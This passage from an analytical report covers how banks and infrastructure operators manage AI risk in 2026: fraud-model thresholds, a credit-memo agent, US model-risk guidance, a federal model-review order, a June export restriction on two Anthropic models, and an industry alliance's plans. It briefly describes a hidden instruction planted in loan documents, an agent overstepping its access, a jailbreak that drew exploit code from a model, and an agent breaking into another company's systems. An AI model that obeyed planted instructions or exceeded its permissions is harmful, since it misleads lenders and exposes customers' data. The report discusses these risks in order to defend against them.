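| Honest payments flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | 8% | 41% |

With the low threshold, the model wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments, yet eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Raising the threshold spares about 9,000 honest customers a day but lets through another 200 frauds, which cost the bank $40,000 if the average fraud costs $200. The low threshold is therefore worth keeping only if each false alarm costs the bank less than about $4.45 in staff time and lost goodwill.

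The model can fail even with a sensible threshold. Criminals change their methods, and a model trained on last year's fraud may miss this year's. The bank learns about missed fraud late, when customers read their statements, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. In some scams, the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, so the payment comes from the customer's own phone, and the customer may answer "yes" to the text message.

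These are serious failures, but banks have long experience with them, and each one usually affects a single payment. They can also measure these failures in bulk by running a new model on last year's payments and comparing its scores with what customers later reported.

### An agent that drafts credit memos

Many uses of generative AI keep an employee involved at every step. Bank of America (2026) describes its EricaAssist tool as a "human-assisted AI agent". More than 18,000 employees use it while serving customers. It offers guidance in under three seconds, and the employee decides what to do with that guidance. The bank says the tool shortens the average call by nearly a minute.

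A longer-running agent does much more between checks. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes about ten ready-made finance agents that Anthropic launched in May. One prepares credit memos, the documents in which bank staff assess whether a borrower is likely to repay. Others check customers' identities or close the books at month-end. Each comes with task instructions, data connections, and smaller agents that handle parts of the work. The bank adds its own risk policies and decides who must approve what.

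Suppose a chain of bakeries asks for a loan to open three more shops. The agent might work through the request like this:

1. It collects the company's accounts and tax returns, the bank's records of earlier loans, and outside credit data.
2. It extracts the figures it needs and notes any missing documents. If the bank allows it, it emails the company to ask for them and picks up the work again when they arrive.
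3. It calculates whether the company earns enough to meet its debt payments, and tests what would happen if sales fell.
4. It drafts the memo, with a recommendation and references to the documents.
5. A loan officer checks the draft against those documents and corrects it. The officer or a credit committee then makes the decision.

An early mistake can carry through the rest of the analysis. The bakeries earn $1.2 million a year that they could use for debt payments, and the agent finds $1 million of payments due, which gives a safe-looking ratio of 1.2. But the agent has missed a footnote about ovens leased for $250,000 a year. The lease raises payments to $1.25 million and lowers the ratio to 0.96, so the company can't cover what it already owes. Because the memo's arithmetic is correct and it is confidently written, a loan officer who reads only the memo will find nothing wrong.

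Such errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent takes 30 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent and it doesn't catch them itself. AIG, one of the ACI's founders, tested Claude on insurance claims and found that, without any adaptation, it was 88% as accurate as a human expert. Newer models probably do better than the one AIG reported on in May, but AIG tested individual judgments, and a chain of them is harder to get right.

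Agents can also fail in ways that a fraud model can't. A dishonest borrower could hide an instruction in a document for any AI that reads it to describe the company as low-risk. An agent with too much access might email another customer's accounts to the bakery. Human review can also weaken, because an officer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

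### Controls inside the banks

Banks rely on three main kinds of control, and they work better for fraud models than for agents.

The first is an approval list. Before employees can use AI for a task, somebody at the bank reviews what data the AI will have access to, what harm a mistake could do and who will be responsible for it. Bank of America's 300 approved uses presumably passed such a review. Moynihan said all of them had "good economics", so the bank was also screening for value. An approval list works well when the use stays the same. But an approval to "draft credit memos" is broad, and an agent with that approval might start emailing borrowers because nobody ruled it out.

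Validation means testing a model before and during use, preferably with testers who didn't build it. The testers check whether the method makes sense and compare its results with what happened. To validate an agent, a bank could have it write memos on 200 old loans and ask experienced officers to grade them. This is slow, the officers may disagree, and the agent may word its answer differently next time. If the AI developer updates the underlying model, the bank has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

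Access limits matter most when the other two controls fail. The credit agent needs only to read one borrower's files and save a draft. If its permissions don't let it see other customers' accounts, approve loans or send money, a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction can't make it do so. But an agent that has to ask a person for every document saves less time.

On JPMorgan's third-quarter call in October, an analyst asked whether rogue agents made it harder for banks to use the technology internally. Dimon answered that the bank already used agents and would continue to, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He called them tools and said users should understand the risks. He was much stricter about outside agents, which JPMorgan would not allow to roam its systems.

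### US guidance on model risk

Banks also have official guidance on managing models, but it does not cover the newest ones. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and oversee models, including those they buy from other companies.

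The regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A fraud score fits this definition well. The regulators exclude generative AI and agents, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains covered, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out.

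The guidance could therefore apply to only part of the credit agent's work. If the agent uses the bank's statistical model to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, the guidance covers that model. It doesn't cover the agent, which chose the model's inputs and wrote up the result, even though the missed lease would have been the agent's mistake.

The guidance is weaker than a rule, even for the models it covers. Regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG (2026) explains that they can still criticize a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. The guidance doesn't cover AI agents, but that wouldn't protect a bank from its supervisors if it lost customers' money through careless use of an agent.

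Bankers disagree about what the exclusion means in practice. One contributor to American Banker (2026) complained that it leaves banks to sort out many questions about agents on their own. Another contributor thought the regulators had left generative AI out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and warned banks not to treat the exclusion as permission.

The text of the guidance supports the warning. *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a blog post by the software seller Roval AI, quotes the sentence after the exclusion, in which the regulators say a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. A bank can apply the same principles to an agent by testing it independently and monitoring its results. But each bank has to decide how much testing is enough, and a bank under pressure to keep up with its rivals has a reason to test less.

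The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They made a similar request in 2021, when the FDIC and four other agencies asked financial institutions how they used and controlled AI. That was before ChatGPT and most of the tools in the banks' July figures existed.

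## June to September 2026: safeguards set by governments and supervisors

While Dimon was asking companies to join a voluntary effort, governments were setting up their own safeguards, most of them also voluntary. The main exception was a US order in June that took two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks. It came ten days after President Trump signed another order ruling out a licensing system for AI.

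### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had dropped plans for a signing in May, when Trump worried that the order would weaken American companies as they compete with China. The May version gave the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model before release, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

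The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also requires CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. That could help the small organizations that had no access to Mythos.

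Section 3 deals with new models and sets out a process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
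3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. A developer could therefore give the government a model on 1 September, give it to trusted partners on 1 October and sell it to everyone else in November. Banks and utilities among the partners would have a month to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals could buy the same model.

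Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump gave up less than it seems, because he couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing or new law authorized it, as the legal publication Just Security pointed out. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. Congress could add the legal duty later.

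The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model could score low and still make mistakes in credit memos or exceed its permissions when it runs as an agent. The order therefore responds to attackers using AI, and companies still have to deal with failures of their own systems.

### The testing framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the document. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying of unclassified documents, "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

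The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders know about the framework only from the order and people who attended such briefings.

#### Who submits a model

Developers do not have to submit anything. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models, which developers keep on servers they control, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the ones they would release, which makes sense because testers learn little about the finished product from an early version.

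The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were around four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that lag holds, by March 2027 people could download an open model, perhaps one without safeguards, that is as good at hacking as a closed model officials tested in August 2026.

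#### What officials test and who sees the result

Officials test AI models' hacking ability, but keep the tasks secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. According to Axios, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

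Under the order, officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to tell the public or the banks and utilities that buy the models. In June the White House had already told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026).

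PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* predicts that banks may nevertheless treat a federal test as a seal of approval. It suggests that they ask suppliers which findings they can share, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether a major upgrade would lead to another review. Even with good answers, a bank wouldn't know what the model will do once it has access to the bank's passwords, payment systems and customer data.

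#### What happens after a bad result

Under the order, a high score on the hacking benchmark makes a model "covered", which can lead to the 30 days of government access and the choice of trusted partners. The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result. It doesn't require the developer to fix anything and gives officials no new power to stop a release.

In practice, a developer would be reluctant to ignore officials' concerns. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before the framework existed and, at the government's request, released them on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners. It released them more widely on 9 July. By then, developers had also seen what action the government could take against Anthropic.

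### The June restriction on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a later Anthropic post, explained that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

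The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It said that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the restriction denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what else the jailbreak could make the model do.

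#### Disputed legal authority

The Commerce Department was using export law in a new way. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.

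The letter also relied on rules meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials some basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

#### Why the government lifted the limits

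On 26 June the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the export restrictions to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaching people who shouldn't have it. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

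Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common standard for the industry.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. If officials adopted a scale like this, developers would have a better idea of which findings might lead to another recall.

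### What a sudden loss of access means for customers

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few companies could have built much on it. The same letter about a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage.

Suppose a bank uses a model every night to check new code for flaws. When the model becomes unavailable on a Friday evening, the bank has to check the code by hand, release it unchecked or stop releasing it. It can buy another model, but must first find out which flaws the replacement misses and how many false alarms it raises. If that takes two weeks, the bank is ready on 26 June, only five days before Fable 5 returns. A second supplier is much more useful if the bank has already tested that supplier's model.

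A backup from a second American supplier protects a bank if the first supplier goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but the US government can restrict both. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

An older model may be a better backup. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a customer that still had its previous setup could have switched back that evening. An open model running on the bank's own computers is even harder to take away, but the bank would have to accept weaker performance and maintain the system itself.

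Companies also need to know who is using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the letter as written, a bank's American engineers in New York could have kept using Fable 5, but their British colleagues in the same office could not have. That would disrupt almost any shared process at a bank like JPMorgan, which has staff in 66 countries.

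The return of access favored large American infrastructure companies. The 26 June exemption covered about 100 vetted US organizations, including banks and infrastructure providers. Their foreign competitors and American companies not on the list had to wait. Officials decide who counts as a trusted partner, which gives the ACI's members a practical reason to want influence in Washington.

### British and international supervisors

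British authorities focused on helping banks learn from one another. In July the Bank of England launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where banks and market infrastructure companies (which run systems such as payments and clearing) compare their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defense. Its members are systemically important companies in UK-headquartered groups. The Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies' conduct, also take part.

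The Bank of England publishes the forum's main themes as articles, mostly for specialists in cybersecurity and AI. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) says that the articles add no regulatory expectations and that some of their content will become outdated. The membership rule appears to exclude the London operations of foreign banks such as JPMorgan, and power and telephone companies aren't members either. The forum can help one bank learn from another's mistakes, but it doesn't address the dependence between industries that led Dimon to call utilities.

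#### The FCA's review

The FCA asked several companies how they were responding to AI-enabled attacks. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the review, companies got the most from frontier models when they combined them with specialist tools, expert staff, thorough checks of the results, and human approval for riskier actions. Without these, the models produced long lists of flaws that were technically possible but hard to confirm, rank or fix.

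Several financial companies said their repair teams couldn't fix flaws as fast as the models found them. Their accounts support the reasoning in the BIS bulletin and the ESRB report. The models could also combine several lower-rated flaws to get into a system, so companies were starting to consider whether an attacker could really use a flaw and which services would suffer, as well as its severity rating.

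The FCA created no new rules, but Linklaters expects supervisors to ask about the subjects the FCA raised, such as who at a company is responsible for its use of frontier AI and how serious risks reach the board. A company that ignores the FCA's voluntary publication may therefore struggle to answer its supervisor's questions a year later.

#### FSI Paper 28

The most comprehensive survey of official responses comes from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the BIS that works with financial supervisors. Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, the institute's Occasional Paper No. 28, compared the responses of authorities in ten countries and territories and the European Union. They found that these authorities were mostly applying existing rules on cyber risk more urgently and were not writing new ones for AI. The main policy options are:

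- **Governance:** Boards treat cyber risk as a strategic matter and settle in advance who can make urgent decisions.
- **Protection:** Companies patch faster, expose fewer systems to attack and check continuously that their defenses work.
- **Recovery:** Companies assume that some attacks will succeed and practice keeping essential services running.
- **Suppliers:** Companies find out where they depend on the same cloud, software or AI provider as everyone else, and plan how to leave it.
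- **Sharing:** Authorities bring banks, technology companies and security agencies together to exchange warnings.

Germany's regulator created a division for technology inspections that take far less time than full reviews. Hong Kong and Singapore set up task forces with the industry. Australia's prudential regulator urged organizations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with others. It also warned of "sovereign access" risk, the danger that a foreign government's decision cuts off access to a supplier, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

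Crisanto and colleagues also recommend that companies using autonomous AI keep a list of their agents and logs of what the agents do, limit their access to data and outside systems, require human approval for important actions, and have a reliable way to stop the agents. US guidance on model risk doesn't cover agents, so this advice is useful for American banks, though Crisanto and colleagues wrote in their own names and no bank has to follow it.

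Faster patching is the most obvious of these recommendations and probably the hardest to carry out. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Verizon report which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The companies in the FCA's review already had too few people to make repairs.

| Measure | Who takes part | Do duties bind? | What participants share | What is public |
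|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Developers of leading closed models, federal officials | No | Models before release | The June order, but not the framework |
| US export controls, 12–30 June | Anthropic, Commerce Department | Yes | Test results and new safeguards | Statements from both sides |
| Bank of England forum | Major UK banks and market infrastructure companies, public authorities | No new duties | Experience of AI in cyber defense | Articles on common themes |
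| FCA review | A number of UK financial companies | No new duties | Experience of AI-related threats | General findings |
| FSI Paper 28 | Three authors, with comments from authorities | No | Examples of national policies | The whole paper |

### The argument over voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary testing say it already works. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and other leading developers later agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that no new law is needed for developers to give CAISI a few weeks with each significantly more capable model. It warns that a mandatory checkpoint would eventually become a political weapon for whichever administration controlled it.

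The June restriction gives that warning some weight, because the government had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated it. But the government acted without a licensing law, so the lack of one did not protect Anthropic from political pressure. A law could have required officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and hear an appeal.

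Voluntary schemes also encourage frankness. A bank is more likely to admit in the Bank of England's forum that its new scanner produced thousands of useless warnings if the admission doesn't lead to a new rule. This frankness has limits, because the bank's supervisors attend the forum and will remember what they heard.

Critics of the American framework make two complaints that seem to conflict. Some think it is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported. Others think the framework is compulsory in practice, as the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

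Both complaints can be right, because the framework affects developers differently. A leading American developer that wants good relations with Washington can hardly refuse to take part, while a developer that officials never invited, or one that releases open models, may face no review.

Competition makes this a bigger problem because a developer that volunteers for a 30-day wait risks losing customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners only 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the wait would have taken up more than half the time between the two releases. A rule that applied to all developers would remove this disadvantage.

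The secrecy has critics on the left and the right. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models to do badly on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most, but this doesn't explain why they also withhold the procedure. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasons for any decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only big companies have read the rules. Small developers can't prepare for a review without knowing what it requires.

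The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments. That question matters outside the United States because much of the independent evidence about Mythos came from the British AI Security Institute.

Anthropic objected to the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This position is partly in its interest, because a large developer can comply with such a law more easily than a small one. Binding rules for releases are still sensible. Banks can exchange lessons voluntarily because each gains from what it learns, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model bears the loss while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

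The US government continued to rely on voluntary commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as self-regulation.

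## September 2026: the enlarged alliance and its work programme

On 29 September 2026, eight weeks after Reuters reported Dimon's calls, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) announced that it had grown from nine companies to nearly fifty. It named Dimon as chair and Gordon Smith as acting chief executive, and set out seven areas of work (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). Two of these mention LLMs, and another, on open-source code, concerns a repair problem that AI has made much larger. The ACI gave no method, budget, deadline or measure of success for any of the seven, and the companies had not publicly agreed on what each of them would do.

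### Members and leaders

The ACI listed its members by sector, with the name of each company's chief executive.

| Sector | Members | Companies | Marked with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 16 | AIG, American Express, Bank of America, Berkshire Hathaway, BNY, Capital One, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Morgan Stanley, Northern Trust, PNC, State Street, Visa, Wells Fargo | Berkshire Hathaway, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |
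| Energy | 9 | American Electric Power, Chevron, Consolidated Edison, Duke Energy, Edison International, ExxonMobil, NextEra Energy, Southern Company, Xcel Energy | ExxonMobil, Southern Company |
| Information technology | 7 | Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Amazon, Cisco, Google |
| Communications | 6 | AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon | AT&T, Verizon |
| Transportation and water | About 10 together | Including American Airlines, Delta and FedEx | Including FedEx |

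The figure for transportation and water is "nearly fifty" minus the 38 members in the other four sectors. About a third of the members are in finance, including Berkshire Hathaway, which helped found the alliance through its energy company but is now listed under finance.

The asterisks probably mark a smaller leadership group, such as an executive committee. Dimon has one, and the others are spread across the sectors as committee seats would be. If so, Amazon and Google, which sell AI to many of the other members, help run the alliance.

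Ben Flatgard, who runs cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan, was chairman in May, but by September Dimon held the post. The change gives the alliance more authority with other companies, since a chief executive can promise money and staff that a policy director can't. It also ties the alliance more closely to JPMorgan and to Dimon, who is reportedly planning his succession. Smith's title suggests that the ACI had not yet settled on a permanent chief executive.

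In 2015 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the president, proposed a similar council of chief executives from electricity, water, transportation, communications and finance. Officials from the agencies responsible for each sector would have sat on it with the executives, whereas the ACI's members are all companies. NIAC expected differences in the sectors' structure and governance to make it harder to get the executives involved and keep them involved. The ACI has the same obstacle because its power companies answer to state utility commissions, its banks to federal supervisors, and its technology companies to no comparable regulator.

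### The seven areas of work

#### Cyber risk from LLMs

The ACI says it will keep studying the cyber risk that LLMs create and put in place "processes to fix vulnerabilities". To fix vulnerabilities, a company has to know what software it runs, search it for flaws, decide which flaws an attacker could exploit in practice, and test and install the patches. Where no patch exists, it has to restrict access to the system or disconnect it.

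Much of this advice is already free. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* set out voluntary basic measures for infrastructure owners of all sizes, starting with an inventory of their equipment. The ACI has not explained how its processes would fit with the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered the Treasury to form in June.

An alliance could help most by sharing the work of testing. Suppose 12 power companies use the same controller, and each needs 40 hours to test a patch for it. Testing separately takes them 480 hours in total. If one company does the full test and the other 11 each spend eight hours checking the patch against their own setup, the total falls to 128. The patch goes in sooner, and the engineers can move on to the next flaw. But a mistake in the shared test could put the same faulty patch into all 12 companies at once, so the local checks have to be thorough.

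One readily available measure is the share of critical flaws that organizations fully fix, which Verizon has reported. The ACI could publish the same figure for its members as a group without exposing any one of them.

#### Physical and cyber attacks

The alliance's promised strategies against "evolving physical and cyber-related attacks" continue the older Tri-Sector group's work. The useful part is finding infrastructure that several industries depend on. If the operators of a data center, a telephone exchange and a water plant learned that they all relied on one substation, they could share the cost of a spare transformer or arrange a second power supply.

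In October, CISA also promised guidance on dependence on outside suppliers, in a strategic plan that mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). The ACI's members could supply facts for that guidance that CISA would struggle to collect itself, especially after its staff cuts.

#### Open-source code

The ACI also wants to create "a way to strengthen open-source code" and keep making it safer. Dimon hadn't mentioned this aim in his August interview. An alliance of rich companies could probably do the most good here, because they all use this code and none has enough reason to pay for its repair alone.

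Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. In early November, about 4,450 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Several ACI members, including JPMorgan, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were partners in the program that searched for these flaws. If the alliance only paid for more searching, it would add to a backlog that volunteers already can't clear.

Lending engineers would help more. Suppose fifty companies each lent two engineers, and each engineer fixed one flaw a week. They would clear that backlog in about 45 weeks, or longer if new reports kept arriving. The volunteer maintainers would still have to check each repair before accepting it. If each check took two hours, they would spend 200 hours a week on it, so the companies would also have to pay them.

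Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Project Glasswing, or about $900 for each of those unpatched flaws. A million dollars from each ACI member would raise about twelve times Anthropic's donation. Sums like these are small for these companies. A million dollars is about 0.005% of JPMorgan's technology budget this year. The ACI has not announced such a fund or said which open-source projects it would help first.

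#### Secure adoption of LLMs

The fourth area is "promoting the secure adoption of LLMs" by organizations that have "appropriate security and risk-management safeguards in place". This could mean helping companies build those safeguards, or only encouraging companies that already have them to use more AI. The ACI also doesn't define "appropriate" or say who will judge it.

The appropriate safeguards depend on what the model can do. At a water company, an LLM might summarize maintenance records, which is low-risk as long as someone checks the summary before acting on it. It might also draft repair orders for a technician to approve. If it runs as an agent that changes pump pressures by itself, the company needs fixed limits that the agent can't override, a record of every change, and staff who can still run the pumps by hand.

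The Financial Stability Institute's paper already has advice for financial companies on AI agents. An ACI standard that turned this advice into tests for power, water and transport companies would fill a gap.

Industrial companies may lack something more basic, adequate monitoring of their operational technology (OT), which is the equipment and software that controls physical machinery such as valves and generators. Lee (2026), the head of the security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor these systems. Dragos specializes in OT security, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But an engineer with no record of how a pump normally behaves will struggle to tell an AI mistake from an attack or a worn bearing, so a company without such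 records isn't ready to let an AI agent control the pump.

#### Government and public policy

Two of the seven areas concern Washington. The ACI wants to have strong contacts with the administration and Congress and to advance "sound public policy" on infrastructure security. Companies already have several routes to officials, including ANCHOR-CI and their trade associations, but the ACI lets the heads of a bank, a power company and a telephone company make the same request together.

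The ACI did not name a bill or rule it supports in either area. A long renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law is an obvious candidate, and one that members should easily agree on. They may disagree about who pays when an AI system causes damage, because some members build the models and most only use them.

#### Recovery

The last area is "response systems" that speed recovery after a damaging attack. Here the ACI can build on CI Fortify, a planning framework for water, energy, transport and communications. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* explains that CISA asks operators to imagine that they can't trust their telephone lines, internet connections or suppliers, and that attackers are already inside their control systems. Operators then have to cut their control systems off from other networks, keep running and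 restore whatever the attackers have damaged.

CI Fortify complicates the promotion of LLMs, because most companies reach an LLM over the internet, through a supplier's computers. A power company that isolates its control systems loses any such model it uses to run them, just when its staff are busiest. It should therefore rehearse isolation without the model. An ACI exercise could test this at several companies at once, and the time each took to restore service would be a good measure of progress.

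### Changes since August

In September the ACI kept AI risk as a broad subject, but it did not promise the shared safeguards that Reuters' unnamed sources had described in August, and it did not ask members to tell one another how they use AI.

The September plan kept more of what Dimon had confirmed on television, including patching and exchanging advice with the government. The joint exercises he had also mentioned would fit under recovery. The simplest explanation is that companies find it easier to agree on defending themselves against outsiders than on rules for their own systems, though the unnamed sources may also have described a more ambitious plan than Dimon had in mind.

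The plan covers the danger of attackers using AI better than any other. Its work on vulnerabilities, open-source code and recovery would help against these attackers whether or not the victim uses AI.

The ACI addressed failures of a company's own AI only in the sentence on secure adoption. It did not mention AI agents in any of the seven areas, although OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. This omission looks more serious as infrastructure companies rely more on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warned on 3 December that AI was becoming integral to the core functions of US infrastructure faster than anyone could safeguard against the risks.

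The ACI does not explicitly mention dependence on a few AI suppliers. It does promise to study "critical dependencies across sectors" and to secure supply chains, and either could cover what members would do if a model suddenly became unavailable, as Anthropic's did in June. Members would have to discuss this with some of those suppliers present.

### Who is in and who is out

Google builds frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to AI through their cloud services, and NVIDIA makes the chips that most of the industry uses. Having these companies in the alliance helps the other members, because a bank that finds a weakness in a cloud service can report it directly to the company that can fix it.

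The seven information technology members do not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Nothing public shows whether Dimon invited them. Their absence is odd because he explained the effort by pointing to Mythos, an Anthropic model. Fortune (2024) reported that a US government advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, assembled that year, included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Microsoft, Google's parent company and NVIDIA. All of these companies except OpenAI are now in the ACI.

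OpenAI and Anthropic have indirect links to the alliance, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. But an investor can't promise early warning of a dangerous new model or change its safeguards. The ACI may regard OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers to infrastructure rather than part of it. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August that the government designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, because an attack on AI systems could spread to many industries.

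Small operators were also missing in September. None of the nine energy members is a town-owned utility or a rural cooperative, and none of the 16 financial members is a community bank. In February the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure had described a tiered membership surrounded by "communities of interest" made up of existing sector organizations and government partners. A small utility might therefore take part through its trade association, but its own manager would not join the large companies in choosing the priorities.

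### Conflicts of interest and access
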